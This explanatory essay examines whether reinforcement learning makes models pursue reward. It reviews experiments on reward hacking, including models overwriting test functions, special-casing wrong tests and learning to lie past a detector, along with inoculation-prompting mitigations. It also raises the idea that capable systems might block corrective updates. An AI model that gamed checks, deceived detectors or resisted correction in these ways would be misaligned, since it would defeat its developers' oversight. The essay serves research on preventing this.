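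Turner's main evidence comes from people, whose brains also have reward circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising the activity of those circuits. A 1986 medical report describes a woman who neglected her family and hygiene to spend whole days stimulating her own brain through an electrode. Turner infers that people normally acquire values such as friendship because they do not directly pursue the signal that trained them. Brains and language models differ in many ways, and Turner treats the comparison as fairly modest evidence.

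Turner and Christiano would also worry about different stages of training. If hints fade, the final reward matters most, but Turner thinks rewards early and midway through training matter more, because by the end a very capable system might be able to block updates it didn't want.

### Would a perfect loss help?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that alignment would be easier, though not easy, if the loss (a number that training lowers, the counterpart of a reward) captured exactly what we want. He is pessimistic for two reasons. First, a system that strongly optimised any reward people know how to write would do something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward button. Second, even training on an exact and simple loss doesn't produce a system that pursues it. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but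 people don't explicitly pursue that.

Yudkowsky also denies that a system automatically adopts the goal in its reward. He disagrees with Turner about whether a more accurate loss would be progress. He seems to argue that a system's false beliefs about the world get corrected because they make it fail, but only the loss can correct wrong aims. If the loss is wrong too, training will reinforce those aims.

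Turner replies that it is unclear what it means for a loss to capture a goal. Someone who claims that a loss is perfectly aligned with writing good novels might mean that a system can reach a low loss only by writing a good novel, or that this would be true in some mathematical idealisation. Or they might mean that training on the loss produces a model that writes good novels when asked. Turner cares about the last of these. Whether a more accurate score helps to produce such a model is a question for experiments, and Turner accepts that it might.

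### A useful approximation that leaks

Rohin Shah, who led the work on the agent that followed the wrong guide, offers a way to reconcile these views. Turner reports that Shah compares "training optimises for reward" to Newtonian mechanics, and the account in terms of individual updates to quantum mechanics. The second account is more accurate but harder to reason with. Shah advises using the simpler one while remembering that it sometimes gives wrong answers.

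The approximation works well for board games. Turner agrees that a designer who wants a chess program should simply reward winning, without asking what a reward for taking the queen would teach it. The whole board is visible, a program can check who won, and the finished system will play the same game it trained on. The approximation fails for CoinRun, where the agent could earn the reward by learning to seek either the coin or the end of the level, and for the 20-step lock, where the learner almost never receives a reward.

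### Doesn't training select for reward?

One objection to Turner is that training keeps whatever earns more reward, so it should eventually produce systems that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

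Commenting on Turner's essay, Christiano says the match between reward and task is rarely perfect. Once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever will lead to reward should work better than trying to complete the task, and Christiano expects gradient descent to favour it. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objects that an agent that already cares about the task might avoid experiences that would change its aims. Christiano thinks this would protect the original aim only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice.

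How quickly a model learns to satisfy a faulty checker instead of completing the task depends heavily on how often it tries to do so at the start. For a rough calculation, suppose the checker is faulty in 1% of episodes. A model that tries to complete the task gets a reward of 1 in the other 99%, while a model that tries to satisfy the checker gets 1 every time, so their average rewards differ by 0.01. Suppose also that a single parameter controls how often the model tries to satisfy the checker, and that REINFORCE updates it with a step size of 0.1. If the model starts by trying to satisfy the checker in 1% of episodes, that share takes about 108,000 episodes on average to reach 50%. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about a billion.

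Christiano's selection pressure is therefore real, but it acts slowly on behaviour that the model rarely produces. Language models may start much closer to that behaviour than the robot with the rubbish bin, because they have already read about rewards during pretraining. Turner has since conceded that the 2022 argument overlooked this. Training could strengthen a language model's reasoning about rewards from the start.

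The evidence on language models depends on what counts as seeking reward. *Steering RL Training* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that was rewarded for solving programming problems but could also get the reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without being prompted to cheat, it learned to do this within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the experimenters observed, and it did so 79% of the time. Turner distinguishes such unintended solutions from valuing the reward signal for its own sake, and points to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. But a model that had picked up the habit of overwriting tests could behave the same way as one that was trying to obtain reward.

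Another reply is that researchers pursue reward even if their systems don't. They compare algorithms, network designs and settings partly by how much reward the trained policies earn, and they keep the best ones. One defender of this reply guesses that newer algorithms, designed to maximise reward in many environments, will produce policies that behave more like reward maximisers. That seems plausible where more reward is available. Selecting for reward wouldn't help in CoinRun, where both goals earned the same reward during training.

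### Hacking after training on honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model can learn to hack when no hacked answer is approved during training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that made an exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

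The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered each problem under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept one that was not a hack, and filtered the results again. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to produce these answers with the system prompt removed.

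The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the hack rate fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. In half of the 146 examples, this reasoning mentioned the tests. In 32%, the model wrote that it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, it saw that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding an exception, and then wrote the correct code. The researchers had approved the code, but they trained the model on the reasoning as well.

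Supervised training pushes hardest on text that the model was unlikely to write, because the push is proportional to one minus the text's probability. Suppose that, without the special prompt, the model has a 5% chance of writing a sentence about making the tests pass and a 90% chance of writing the correct code. The sentence gets a push of 0.95 and the code a push of 0.10. If the special prompt had made the sentence 60% likely, its push would have been only 0.40. Removing the prompt therefore makes the model learn more from the suspicious reasoning in that sentence than from the correct code.

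Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before this training. For every model, training without the system prompt still led to more hacking than training with it. Perhaps models that already hacked a lot had little to learn from reasoning about tests and more to learn from seeing honest code.

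### What commenters disputed

Readers raised several objections, and one suspected that filtering had removed the problems the model would naturally hack, so that the most hack-like behaviour left was talking about hacks without committing them. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had sampled ten answers per problem. Even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten answers is honest, so many such problems stay in the data.

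Another reader suggested that the language model judging the answers had missed some hacks. The researchers had looked through many examples by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.

Several readers found the result less surprising than its title suggested. Developers already use a similar technique, *context distillation*, to make a model behave as if a helpful prompt were still there. The researchers agreed that the direction of the effect was unsurprising, but found it surprising that the effect could outweigh training on honest answers alone. They had also said the training and test problems came from the same distribution, but a commenter pointed out that the experiment still involved a shift, because the researchers removed hacked answers in training but not in testing.

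The headline comparison is also open to criticism. Training on honest answers without the prompt produced almost as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. But the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. In a fairer comparison, with the prompt removed in both cases, training on hacks produced the most hacking of all.

The most useful missing experiment would be to train on the code without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. The researchers agreed that the experiment would be valuable. They also wrote that their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

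Turner counted the result as a success for the chisel view, since training had strengthened both the answer and the reasoning that led to it. One commenter objected that the experiment shows that a model repeats lines of reasoning that appear in its training text, but not that an update strengthens the particular *internal* computation that produced an action. An update could make the same words more likely in some other way.

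The result also fits Christiano's view better than it first appears to. He warned that an overseer who sees only a decision, and not the process behind it, may reward a bad decision highly. For example, a painting may look original until the overseer learns what the artist copied. In the coding experiment, the labels were perfect for the final answers but did not cover the reasoning. A more complete score would have penalised suspicious reasoning, which might have prevented the effect. But the researchers are wary of this remedy because a model trained that way may learn to hide its intentions.

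### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

If removing a bad prompt before training can create hacking, adding one might prevent it. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. separately tested this idea, called *inoculation prompting*. They trained models on examples with an unwanted property, using prompts that asked for that property. The models then showed less of it under ordinary prompts.

The same arithmetic suggests why. If the prompt says to lie, a lie is already likely, so training on it changes the model little. Without that prompt, the lie would be unlikely, and training would have to change the model more.

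*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, by Azarbal, Gillioz and others, extends the idea to reinforcement learning. The model answers under a prompt that discourages a certain kind of misbehaviour, and the reward function scores the answers as usual. Before the update, the researchers replace the prompt with a more permissive one, so the model learns from its answers as if the prompt had allowed the misbehaviour.

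In one experiment, the reward again favoured code that passed an incorrect test. Ordinary training increased hacking to as much as about a third of answers. When the model wrote its answers under a prompt against hacking and was trained on them under a prompt that allowed it, about 11% of answers were hacks and more than half were correct.

In another test, a reward model learned from a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The reward model's training data gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught lies at random, lying would score −0.1 on average, which is worse than honesty. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can score higher by lying. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. Using an honesty prompt to generate answers and a neutral prompt for training lowered the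 rate by 1.7 points.

The developer needs some idea of what might go wrong but may not need the details. When the researchers rewarded chat answers by crude measures, such as keyword counts, a prompt that invited the model to overfit the evaluation in general worked better than one that described the specific trick. Irrelevant prompts did not help there, but in the lie-detector test even random prompt changes could work, because they limited how far each update moved the model. Some of the benefit in that test therefore had little to do with what the prompts meant.

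The researchers also tried a better detector, which caught 95% of lies.

| Llama-3.1-8B with the better detector | Deceptive answers | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Changed prompts | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

Ordinary training now reduced deception, and changing the prompts did not reduce it further. In a discussion of *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, the researchers accepted a commenter's point that the method had lowered reward here. The method can also make a model slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because training repeatedly pairs a request to lie with an honest answer.

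These results partly support both views. The same flawed reward produced very different models depending on the prompt, so Turner is right that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns. But improving the detector turned training that taught lying into training that reduced it, which is the kind of benefit we would expect from Yudkowsky's remark. When the researchers changed the prompt, they also still had to know that they wanted honesty and say so, though they said it in a prompt instead of a score.

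### What might a faded hint leave behind?

None of these experiments settles whether temporary rewards leave unwanted aims behind. Suppose a robot dog earns a small reward for lifting its front paws early in training, and the engineer later removes it. If lifting the paws makes the robot slower, the task reward will discourage the habit. If the habit doesn't reduce the task reward, or appears only in situations that later training doesn't include, later updates won't remove it. Removing the temporary reward therefore doesn't by itself undo its effects on the network.

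The coding experiment makes this worry more credible, because reasoning that nobody meant to encourage still affected later behaviour. But the suspicious reasoning was in the data throughout, so the experiment had no stage in which an early influence faded. One commenter proposed adding such a stage by continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning while still removing every hack. Another expected hacking to fall eventually if training on the honest answers continued for longer. Neither idea has been tested.

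Turner is fairly relaxed about leftover aims, because people care about many things at once and an AI might treat people well as long as concern for them is one of its stronger values. Turner also argues that an AI that came to value something early on would try to protect it during later training. This is reassuring if the value is good, but the same argument implies that the AI would also protect a value that shaping produced by accident. Turner acknowledges that a capable system with bad values could probably avoid the updates that would correct them. One reader of the essay accepted the whole chisel argument and concluded that it makes alignment harder, because designers have even less control than they thought.

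The experiments provide little evidence about such systems, because they used models that could not block their own updates and measured hacking, lying and flattery over fairly short training runs. They do not show whether a far more capable system would come to value reward itself, or whether anyone could write an objective that such a system could safely maximise.

Researchers could train one group of agents with a hint that fades and another on the task reward alone, until both do equally well at the task. They could then put both groups in situations where following the old hint no longer helps, and see whether the first group still follows it.
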